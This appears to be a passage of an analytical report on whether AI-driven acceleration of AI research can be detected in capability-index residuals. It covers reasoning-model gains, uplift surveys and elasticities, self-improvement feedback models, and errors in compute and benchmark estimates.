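The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 show how much a single new kind of training can add to the residual. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. GPT-4o would have needed about 9× as much to match o1 on a benchmark of difficult science questions. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the figure is about 10×, with individual estimates ranging from 1× to 100×. The extra reasoning training probably increased total training compute by less than 20%.

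With the average k, ten times the compute is worth 9.2 ECI points. The extra training compute accounts for at most 0.7 of those points. The remaining 8.5 exceed the illustrative developer's residual for a whole year. Actual scores from Epoch AI are broadly in line with this. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.4, and o1, released a month later, scores 142.7. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1, released less than four weeks later, scores 139.7.

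Epoch AI estimates from two Claude models that about half of the gain came from the training and the other half from letting the model think for longer before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking. None of that counts as training compute, so the residual includes the whole gain.

Ho and colleagues dated the near-doubling of growth to April 2024 by fitting two straight lines to long-run frontier capability data and choosing the meeting point that gave the best fit. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports the same break on the ECI, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The method detected accelerations in an average of 38% of the simulated datasets that contained none, so this result needs support from other evidence.

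Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of capability. To judge how well each curve predicted the capabilities of later models, Epoch AI fitted it to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

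Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit across the three was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

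A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, an index from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on that kind of work. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a break in the trend. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Mertens and colleagues similarly found that shared methods improved efficiency 11-fold on a hard mathematics benchmark, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. Some of the acceleration may therefore reflect what developers chose to train for.

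The April 2024 break came five months before the first reasoning models. The fitting method may explain the gap. If the two fitted lines have to meet, the fit cannot jump, so a sudden rise in the autumn would pull the bend towards an earlier date. An analyst should not expect to date a trend break to within a few months, or to match it to a particular event by timing alone.

The residual test gave a false positive in 2024. With the average k and steady compute growth, the residual rose about fivefold. A developer that claimed in 2025 that AI had doubled its rate of algorithmic progress would have passed the test easily. But there is little sign that AI was helping researchers that much, and in METR's trial it slowed programmers down. Signs of uplift in the code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, are more recent. Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which contributors merged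 very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. The 2024 break most likely happened because people found a new way to train models and then put more resources into it.

The "before" period should therefore start after reasoning models arrived. A developer that only kept pace with the industry's later rate of 14 ECI points a year would seem to have sped up by 75% if compared with the earlier rate of 8. But a later baseline does not protect against the next change of this kind, and a new training method could also explain the acceleration that Anthropic reported in 2026.

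### More researchers and more experiments

More compute for experiments, like a larger research staff, can raise the residual without any help from AI, because the test subtracts only the compute used to train the final model.

Compute for experiments matters because small tests can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought describes the opposite problem, in which a method with a modest advantage in a small experiment has a very large advantage in a big training run. A company that can run larger experiments will notice such methods sooner and needs less skill to recognise them.

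There is no good public estimate of how much growth in staff or chips has added to the residual. Steady growth is less of a concern because it contributes to the residual in both periods. The risk is a sudden expansion at the same time as the claimed speedup. This is realistic because Anthropic and OpenAI have both been increasing their spending on compute several-fold a year. An analyst who knows only how much compute the finished models used cannot tell how much went to experiments.

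### Distillation and other uncounted compute

Distillation raises the residual because analysts usually leave the larger model's training compute out of the small model's figure. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which was distilled from BERT and kept 97% of its performance with 3% of its training compute. DistilBERT looks more than 30 times as efficient if only its own compute is counted, but it could not have existed without BERT. Text that a model writes for later training has a similar effect, because the compute used to generate it is also missing from the figure.

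The problem is smaller for a developer's best models, though still present, since distillation mostly helps a small model approach its teacher's level. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5, and notes that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1.

The potential error is large. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with ten times the compute of the model it releases. Counting both multiplies the compute figure by 11, which, with a k of 0.168, shifts as much as 9.6 ECI points from the residual to the compute part. This is an upper limit because the teacher may serve other purposes, so not all of its compute should be assigned to one student. But if a developer starts to distil from a large unreleased model in the same year that it reports an AI speedup, distillation alone could raise its residual by more than a normal year's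 growth.

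## How far the residual should rise if a claimed speedup is real

If AI is speeding up a developer's research, the residual should rise, but usually by much less than the published figure suggests. Developers report figures for code merged, tasks completed, staff productivity and overall progress. An analyst can compare only the overall progress figure directly with the residual. For the others, the analyst first has to estimate uplift and then the progress multiplier it would produce.

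### What each kind of claim measures

Merged code is the measure least closely related to the residual. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and part of Anthropic's eightfold increase is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude delivered over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer supervising it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Fixes of this kind save a lot of time but probably do little to make the next model more capable.

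Faster coding also creates delays elsewhere. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same problem at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output, because reviews took longer and more updates needed revision.

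OpenAI's figures on completed tasks are closer to research itself. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

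A completion rate gives a rough idea of uplift. Suppose these tasks are typical of researchers' work, a completed task takes no human time and a failed one saves none. Researchers then need only 54% of the time they used to, so uplift is 1/0.54, or about 1.9. The same calculation for March gives 1/0.77, or about 1.3. The true figures could be higher, because a failed attempt may still help, or lower, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results. Longer tasks also need more supervision. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

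An extra hour of agent time may be worth far less than an extra hour of a researcher's, so OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday does not mean that its research staff has in effect quadrupled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly.

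In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 research staff about uplift directly, asking how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Limiting the question to those projects removes one source of exaggeration, since it excludes work that people did only because AI made it easy. The median answer was about 4×, though Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a February survey about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave a median of 2×. Uplift could have doubled within weeks, but such a fast rise is also a reason to doubt the absolute numbers.

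### From uplift to the residual

Research takes both labour and computing power for experiments. A simple model multiplies the two:

R = L^e × E^(1 − e)

Here R is research output, L is labour, E is experiment compute, and e is the elasticity of progress to researcher output, meaning the percentage rise in research output when labour rises by 1%. An uplift of u has the same effect as multiplying L by u. If experiment compute stays the same and the rate of progress is proportional to research output, the progress multiplier is

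m = u^e

Algorithmic efficiency then improves m times as fast, and the residual becomes m times as large. For the illustrative developer, whose residual was 6.7 points a year, the predicted rise is 6.7 × (m − 1). If AI already provided an uplift of u₀ in the earlier period, the ratio of the later residual to the earlier one is only (u/u₀)^e. A rise in uplift from 2 to 4 therefore gives the same ratio as a rise from 1 to 2.

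The elasticity is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, its elasticity for each input equals that input's share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would make e about 0.33 and turn an uplift of 4 into a multiplier of 1.6. That estimate dates from 2024, and the share may have changed since. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rough figure of 0.55, which would give a multiplier of 2.1 for the same uplift.

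Estimates for AI progress as a whole are lower, because they include the gains from larger training runs. Todd estimates that an uplift of 1.6 would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.2. With an elasticity of 0.55, the same uplift makes the residual 1.3 times as large.

### When experiment compute holds research back

Under m = u^e, the multiplier has no upper limit. That is unrealistic if labour and compute are poor substitutes, because researchers who work faster end up waiting for the same experiments. Economists describe such cases with an elasticity of substitution below 1. At a value of 0.5, the multiplier becomes

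m = 1 / (e/u + 1 − e)

where e is now the elasticity before AI help begins. This is the same formula as Amdahl's law in computing, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. As u grows, e/u shrinks towards zero and m approaches 1/(1 − e).

With an elasticity of 0.55, the multiplier cannot exceed 2.2, however productive researchers become. An uplift of 4 gives a multiplier of 1.7, and a multiplier of 2 requires an uplift of 11, whereas under the simpler formula an uplift of only 3.5 is needed. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt to use changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how well one can replace the other in AI research, but the results were inconclusive.

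### What Anthropic's 4× survey implies

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the source of the average uplift of 4 and the multiplier below 2, adds that reaching 2 would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Anthropic did not publish the elasticity behind this estimate, but the numbers almost determine it. If an uplift of 40 gives a multiplier of 2, then

e = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

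and an uplift of 4 gives a multiplier of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. The illustrative developer's residual would rise from 6.7 to 8.7 points a year, an increase of only 2 points. "Roughly ten times" is imprecise, but the result does not depend on it much. If the necessary increase in uplift is fivefold, the residual rises by 2.5 points, and if it is twentyfold, by 1.6.

A fourfold productivity gain could therefore raise the residual by less than a third, so Anthropic's claim could be true even if the residual has not doubled. Whether the data are good enough to detect a change of 2 points is a separate question.

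The 2-point prediction depends more on what Anthropic means by "overall progress". If the term includes gains from larger training runs, and AI doesn't change those gains, the illustrative developer's residual would have to triple for overall growth to double. That implies an elasticity of 0.29 and a multiplier of 1.5 for an uplift of 4, so the residual rises by 3.4 points.

The estimate also depends on assuming a constant elasticity. If labour and compute are instead poor substitutes, the Amdahl formula applies, and e has to be 0.51 for an uplift of 40 to give a multiplier of exactly 2. An uplift of 4 then already gives a multiplier of 1.6, and the residual rises by 4.2 points. The compute bottleneck implies a larger speedup today because it flattens the curve as uplift grows, so a curve that reaches 2 only at an uplift of 40 must rise mostly at low uplifts. The same statement from Anthropic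 can thus imply a rise of 2 points or of more than 4, depending on the formula.

### Kwa's estimate from merged code

Kwa estimates that eight times the code implies an uplift of about 2.8, which may seem to contradict Anthropic's figure. The estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other research work. If code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers will spend less time coding, so producing eight times as much code requires AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold gain per hour is enough. Kwa calculates an uplift of 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second. If AI speeds up important code less than routine code, the range is about 2.3 to 2.7.

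The weak assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's central correction for this is a factor of 1.83, which reduces the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague who disagrees with Kwa about how much one metric can show, suggests that AI code may be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it may have very little value. If so, the real increase in code would be about 2.5-fold and the uplift only 1.6. An uplift above 2 is therefore plausible but not established.

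Even if Kwa's figure is right, it is consistent with Anthropic's "below 2", because Kwa's figure is for the uplift of individual researchers and Anthropic's is for overall progress. An uplift of 2.8 gives a multiplier of 1.2 with the elasticity that Anthropic's figures imply and 1.8 with Greenblatt's, both below 2.

Kwa and Anthropic disagree mainly about the elasticity. Kwa expects the multiplier to reach 2 at an uplift of about 3.5, and thought in July 2026 that this could happen within a year or so. Anthropic's figures imply that reaching 2 would take an uplift of around 40. If Kwa is right about the elasticity and Anthropic's staff are right about their own productivity, Anthropic had already passed the doubling that counts as dramatic under its safety policy.

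### How the prediction changes over time

The formulas give the research speedup at one moment, and capability scores reflect it only later. Staff at Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card came out, so the 4× in the survey applies to research that would go into later models.

Uplift also changes while that research is under way. Suppose it grows from 1 to 4 over a year, by the same percentage each month. With an elasticity of 0.55, the multiplier reaches 2.1 by the end of the year but averages only 1.5. Models that incorporate the whole year's research would show less than half the rise that the latest survey seems to imply.

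Ideas also become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation, in which the rate of progress depends on research effort and on how much progress researchers have already made. In their rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year, so developers have needed ever more research to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

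A one-time jump in research output therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. In the simplest version of the model that fits these numbers, each unit of research adds a fixed amount to efficiency:

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency without AI help | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Efficiency if AI doubles research output | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Extra growth in the residual that year | | 46% | 11% |

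If efficiency starts at 1, research without AI adds 2 units in the first year and 6 in the second. With AI help, it adds 4 and then 12. Efficiency therefore grows fivefold in the first year and 3.4-fold in the second, instead of threefold in each. The residual depends on the logarithms of these factors, so it is 46% above normal in the first year and 11% above in the second. The residual stays high only if uplift keeps growing. Using several years of data reduces noise but also averages in the years when the effect has mostly faded.

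AI may also speed up only improvements that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect such gains to come in spurts. For example, if two parts of a training process each use half of the compute and AI cuts one part's compute to a tenth, the total falls only to 55% of what it was. Further improvements to the same part would barely affect the residual.

Feedback works in the opposite direction. Faster research produces better models, which could make research faster still. Cunningham and colleagues find that this process can keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

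- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which they put at about 1;
- the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.72, which they put at 6.5;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point.

The last of these therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, it grew by a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9%, per point, which is well below the threshold. Even 9% is probably too high, because research also depends on compute. With an elasticity of 0.55, research output grew by only about 5% per point.

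The figure of 6.5 comes from a regression across models of different ages, which overstates the compute slope. This error matters little if the analyst derives efficiency growth from the same slope, because the product of the first two quantities then equals the residual in points divided by the growth rate of research effort. For the illustrative developer, that product is 6.7 / ln 3, or 6.1, and the threshold is 16%.

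At 5% per point, feedback is below the threshold, but a lasting increase in research effort would still eventually raise efficiency about 1.4 times as much as it would without feedback. The extra gain would arrive over several generations of models. The 5% and 9% are averages, and the return from recent points may be higher. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists who developed the model, write in a note for METR (2026) that the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the model's most uncertain link. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

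Such an acceleration could begin before anyone can see it in capability scores. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the delay between an improvement in AI and the extra research it makes possible. The model centers on a reproduction number, similar to the one in epidemiology, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When this number is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next, but by at most a factor of the reproduction number per cycle, however fast the research. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a lead of one point over the old trend would grow to at most 1.44 points after a year.

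Rapid progress can also occur without self-amplifying feedback, for example when a company buys more compute. The residual test can support a claim that research has sped up, but it is a poor way to tell whether the speedup will sustain itself.

### Predicted rises for the main claims

The table shows the rise in the residual, in ECI points a year, when m = u^e is applied to the illustrative developer, assuming steady compute growth and no AI help in the earlier period. It doesn't allow for lags or diminishing returns, either of which cuts the first year's rise by about half in the examples above.

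| Claim | Uplift | e = 0.19 (implied by Anthropic) | e = 0.33 (salary share) | e = 0.55 (Greenblatt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 46% of tasks completed at OpenAI | 1.85 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Eight times the code, following Kwa | 2.83 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Staff survey at Anthropic | 4 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.7 |

A progress multiplier of 2 would raise the residual by 6.7 points whatever the elasticity, but the uplift needed to produce that multiplier is about 40 in the first case, 8 in the second and 3.5 in the third. The elasticity matters as much as the uplift, since it changes the predicted rise for Anthropic's survey by a factor of almost four. An analyst should therefore choose an elasticity before looking at the capability data. Otherwise, almost any rise between 2 and 8 points could seem to confirm the same claim of a fourfold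 uplift.

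## How uncertain the compute figures and capability scores are

If Anthropic's staff are right about their fourfold uplift, the residual should rise by 2 to 8 ECI points a year. An outsider can detect that rise only if the errors in the estimates of compute growth and capability growth are smaller than the rise itself. Either estimate can be wrong by several points a year.

### Estimating the compute of a closed model

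Leading developers mostly do not publish how much compute they used to train their best models. Analysts at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimate it from the hardware or from the size of the model. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × training time × operations per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. If 100,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider may know roughly how many chips a data centre holds, but has to guess how many were used to train a particular model and for how long. The chip's speed is also uncertain, because it depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a wrong guess about the format causes a twofold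 error.

The other method uses the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the correction. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters that process each token. This method works well for open-weight models, because anyone can count their parameters. For closed models, the parameter and token counts are usually both guesses.

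Epoch AI gives the estimates in its database a confidence rating, which it defines by 90% intervals. The test depends on compute growth, however, so errors that are the same for every model cancel out. An analyst who always estimates half the true figure still gets the right residual. The trouble comes from errors that differ between models. If an analyst misjudges one year's compute growth by a factor f, the compute part is wrong by k ln f. With a k of 4 ECI points, the errors for the illustrative developer are:

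| Error in one year's compute growth | Error in the residual, ECI points | Share of the 6.7-point residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 0.7 | 11% |
| 1.5× | 1.6 | 24% |
| 2× | 2.8 | 41% |
| 3× | 4.4 | 66% |
| 5× | 6.4 | 96% |

A twofold error is easy to make, and its effect is larger than the 2-point rise that Anthropic's own figures imply. The last row shows the effect of assuming the industry's fivefold compute growth for a developer whose compute did not grow.

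OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5, which came out a little over five months earlier. If training compute had grown at the industry's rate between the two models, it would explain 2.8 of those points, leaving a residual of 9.5 that compute does not explain. But GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If it used half as much, compute's contribution was −2.8 points and the residual was 15.1.

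Comparing two periods can double the error, because the model that ends the first period also begins the second. Suppose the illustrative developer releases three models a year apart, nothing changes in its research, and an analyst overestimates the middle model's compute by a factor of two. The residual then appears to be 3.9 points in the first year and 9.5 in the second, a 2.4-fold rise caused entirely by the overestimate.

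Measuring over a longer period reduces the uncertainty in the yearly rate, since the same error is spread over more years. If each compute estimate has a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the estimated growth in compute between two models is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7 in either direction. This is equivalent to an uncertainty of 6.2 points a year if the models were released a year apart, or 3.1 if they were released two years apart.

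### Which operations to count

The k of 0.168 comes from Llama models, which used nearly all of their compute for pretraining. Reinforcement learning takes a larger share in newer models. If its share of a developer's training compute rises from 5% to 50% in a year, an analyst who counts only pretraining will underestimate compute growth by a factor of 1.9 and overstate the residual by 2.6 points.

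Adding pretraining and reinforcement learning compute together may not be right either, because it assumes that an operation has the same value in both phases. The first reasoning models are evidence against this, since they gained far more from a little extra training than they would have from the same compute in pretraining. Nobody outside the companies has measured a k for the current mixture, so the best an analyst can do is report the residual with and without reinforcement learning compute.

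Synthetic data, which is text a model writes for later training, is a smaller source of uncertainty unless the developer discards most of it. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the model that writes the data is as large as the model trained on it and the developer keeps every token, counting the writing raises compute by a third, worth 1.2 points. If the developer keeps only one token in five, it raises compute 2.7-fold, worth 3.9 points. Counting a distilled model's teacher can matter more, adding up to 9.6 points in the earlier example, where the teacher took ten times as much compute as its student.

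The compute figure should exclude failed runs because they did not contribute to training the finished model. Anything the staff learned from them is research, which the residual is supposed to include. A developer that abandons a full-size run and starts again uses twice as much compute, and counting both runs would lower the residual by 2.8 points.

It is less obvious whether to count the compute used for synthetic data and teacher models, but treating it consistently matters more than which option is chosen. If it always makes up the same share of total compute, leaving it out does not affect the measured growth in compute. Leaving it out does distort the test when a developer changes its practice around the time of the claimed speedup.

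### How the index joins easy and hard benchmarks

The capability scores come from a statistical fit, in which a model of capability C has a predicted score of σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty D. The slope α is larger when the benchmark's tasks are closer to each other in difficulty, and a large α means that scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a small range of capability.

The fit can compare models that share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks, A and B, both have an α of 0.2 per ECI point, and one model scores 88% on A and 50% on B. On this curve, a score of 88% means the model is 10 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 50% means the two are equal, so B is 10 points harder than A. A newer model that scores 88% on B is therefore 20 points above A's difficulty, even if nobody tested it on A.

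The real fit estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, and included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

The method is least precise when a benchmark is nearly too easy or too hard for a model. With an α of 0.2, raising a benchmark score from 50% to 52% adds 0.4 ECI points, while raising it from 95% to 97% adds 2.7 and from 97% to 99% adds 5.6. A few wrongly marked questions can therefore change the ECI score substantially when a model is close to 100%.

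A perfect score is a bigger problem, because the S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so an exact fit would require infinite capability. A common remedy is to clip perfect scores to a slightly lower value, but the choice of value is arbitrary. With the same α, treating a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% adds 11.6 points to the capability that this benchmark alone implies. Other benchmarks reduce the effect on the final score but don't eliminate it. Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the current index has this problem.

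New and difficult benchmarks have the opposite problem. Hardly any model does well on them, so most of the data lie on the flat lower part of the curve, which makes its middle hard to locate. Ho and colleagues think this causes their method to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. As stronger models take these tests, the difficulty estimates change, which also changes the scores of models released earlier.

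### Published error ranges

Epoch AI calculates intervals for the index by refitting it to 500 resampled versions of the data. The results from 1 September 2026 include:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7 to 155.1 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 | 3.3 |
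| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 | 5.8 |

The intervals more than doubled in width in less than a year. Some of this increase comes from how Epoch AI anchors the scale. GPT-5 scores 150 by definition, so it has no interval, while scores far above it also carry uncertainty about the size of a point. The rest of the increase probably comes from the shortage of hard benchmarks. Models with patchy results can have much wider intervals, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8.

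If two models released a year apart each have an independent error of ±3 points, the growth between them has an error of about ±4.2 points. The actual error should be somewhat lower, because recent models take many of the same tests and share some of the error. Epoch AI has since changed the method again. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified uncertainties and allows direct comparison of two models, which is closer to what the test needs.

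Fitting a line through many models reduces the error further. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier as a whole improves by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That interval equals 10.7 to 15.9 ECI points a year, which leaves a residual of 4.3 to 9.5 points after subtracting 6.4 for compute. This range is based on several years of models from every developer, so it will be wider for a single developer with three or four major releases since its claimed speedup.

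### Choice of benchmarks and training for the test

Resampling shows how much the scores depend on which results happened to be in the data, but it cannot reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share. The index probably has at least one such bias, because developers train models for the skills that prominent benchmarks measure, especially programming and mathematics. If a developer gains 2 extra points in a year this way, its residual rises by 30% even though its models have improved less than that at other skills. No one has published an estimate of the actual size of this effect.

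A single overall score also hides how models differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares Epoch AI's general index with versions that use only one subject. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. Which model scores higher therefore depends on the subject, and so does the rate of growth. If an earlier OpenAI model had scored the same in every subject, the mathematics index would show 6 more points of growth up to Astra than the software engineering index.

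Ho and colleagues found the same kind of specialisation in the errors of their fit. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the reverse. On benchmarks with results for more than 40 models, the single capability score explained an average of 81% of the variation. That is accurate enough to rank models released years apart, but the speedup test has to detect changes of a few points between one company's models, and a shift in the company's priorities could produce changes of that size.

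Scores also change even when the model stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the September data and 162 in Lee's later comparison. An analyst should therefore take all scores from one version of the index rather than subtract an old published score from a new one. Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, avoids some of the public benchmarks' weaknesses, but outsiders cannot inspect most of its tests.

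### METR's attempt to measure longer tasks

The shortage of hard tasks was an early problem for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly everything in the test suite. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long a person would need for them.

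In Ho and colleagues' data, a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability on their original scale. The time-horizon interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12.5, which corresponds to 0.68 units on that scale, or 16 ECI points, more than a year of growth at the frontier. Its ECI interval is only 3.3 points wide, because the index can draw on many other tests.

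METR responded with a new set of tasks in November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the old suite, and others have no single right answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

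These results matter for the test because judgement is a large part of research. A model that improves quickly at tasks with checkable answers may improve more slowly at choosing what to study, and the ECI would mostly measure its progress on the checkable tasks. Tests of judgement could correct this, but they need human graders, who are slow and expensive and often disagree. Very long tasks are also difficult to use because few people will spend weeks on a task to establish how long it takes.

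The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to 5.4 ECI points. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short and the doubling time would also be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

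### Compute spent on each answer

A model usually does better if it can think for longer or make several attempts, and any gain from this inference compute goes into the residual. About half of the first reasoning models' gain of roughly 9 ECI points came from thinking longer, with 10 to 20 times as many tokens. As a rough estimate based on that rate, doubling the tokens per answer adds 1.1 to 1.4 points, and raising them fivefold adds 2.5 to 3.2.

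OpenAI's Pro models spend more compute on each answer than the standard versions. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5. The difference was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. These differences are within the error ranges, but the increase suggests that extra inference compute now raises scores more than it did, or that OpenAI uses more of it.

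Mixing standard and Pro versions can badly distort the trend. OpenAI's scores rose by 12.2 points a year from GPT-5 to the standard GPT-5.5, but by 16.5 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which was released the same day. The difference of 4.3 points a year is about two-thirds of the illustrative developer's residual. Epoch AI's frontier trend of 14 points a year also includes both kinds of model, because it uses whichever model had the highest score at release.

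In 2026, people disputed how much of recent progress came from spending more on inference. Redwood Research examined the cost of running models on METR's tasks and concluded that most of the progress "probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling". One reader proposed comparing how fast costs double with how fast time horizons double. Suppose time horizons double every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. If the cost of the longest tasks a model can do also rises eightfold a year, the cost of automating an hour of human work stays the same. If the cost of those tasks rises sixteenfold, the cost per hour doubles every year, and progress of that kind will eventually become unaffordable.

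The check is useful for forecasting but is not enough for the residual test, because even sustainable inference spending can raise scores without any change in research. A developer whose chips become cheaper to run could let its models reason for three times as long at the same price, and its residual would grow by about 2 points. An analyst therefore needs scores measured at a fixed number of tokens, or at a fixed cost adjusted for hardware prices. Even then, some of the benefit is hard to attribute, because models learn through training to use long chains of reasoning well.

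### Whether a point is always the same size

All of these sizes assume that a point near the top of the ECI represents as much improvement as a point near the bottom. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. On a thermometer, by contrast, the step from 10 to 11 degrees represents the same amount of heating as the step from 20 to 21. A benchmark may rank models correctly without measuring how much better one is than another. If the paper is right, the claim that "capability is growing twice as fast" depends on the choice of scale as much as on the models.
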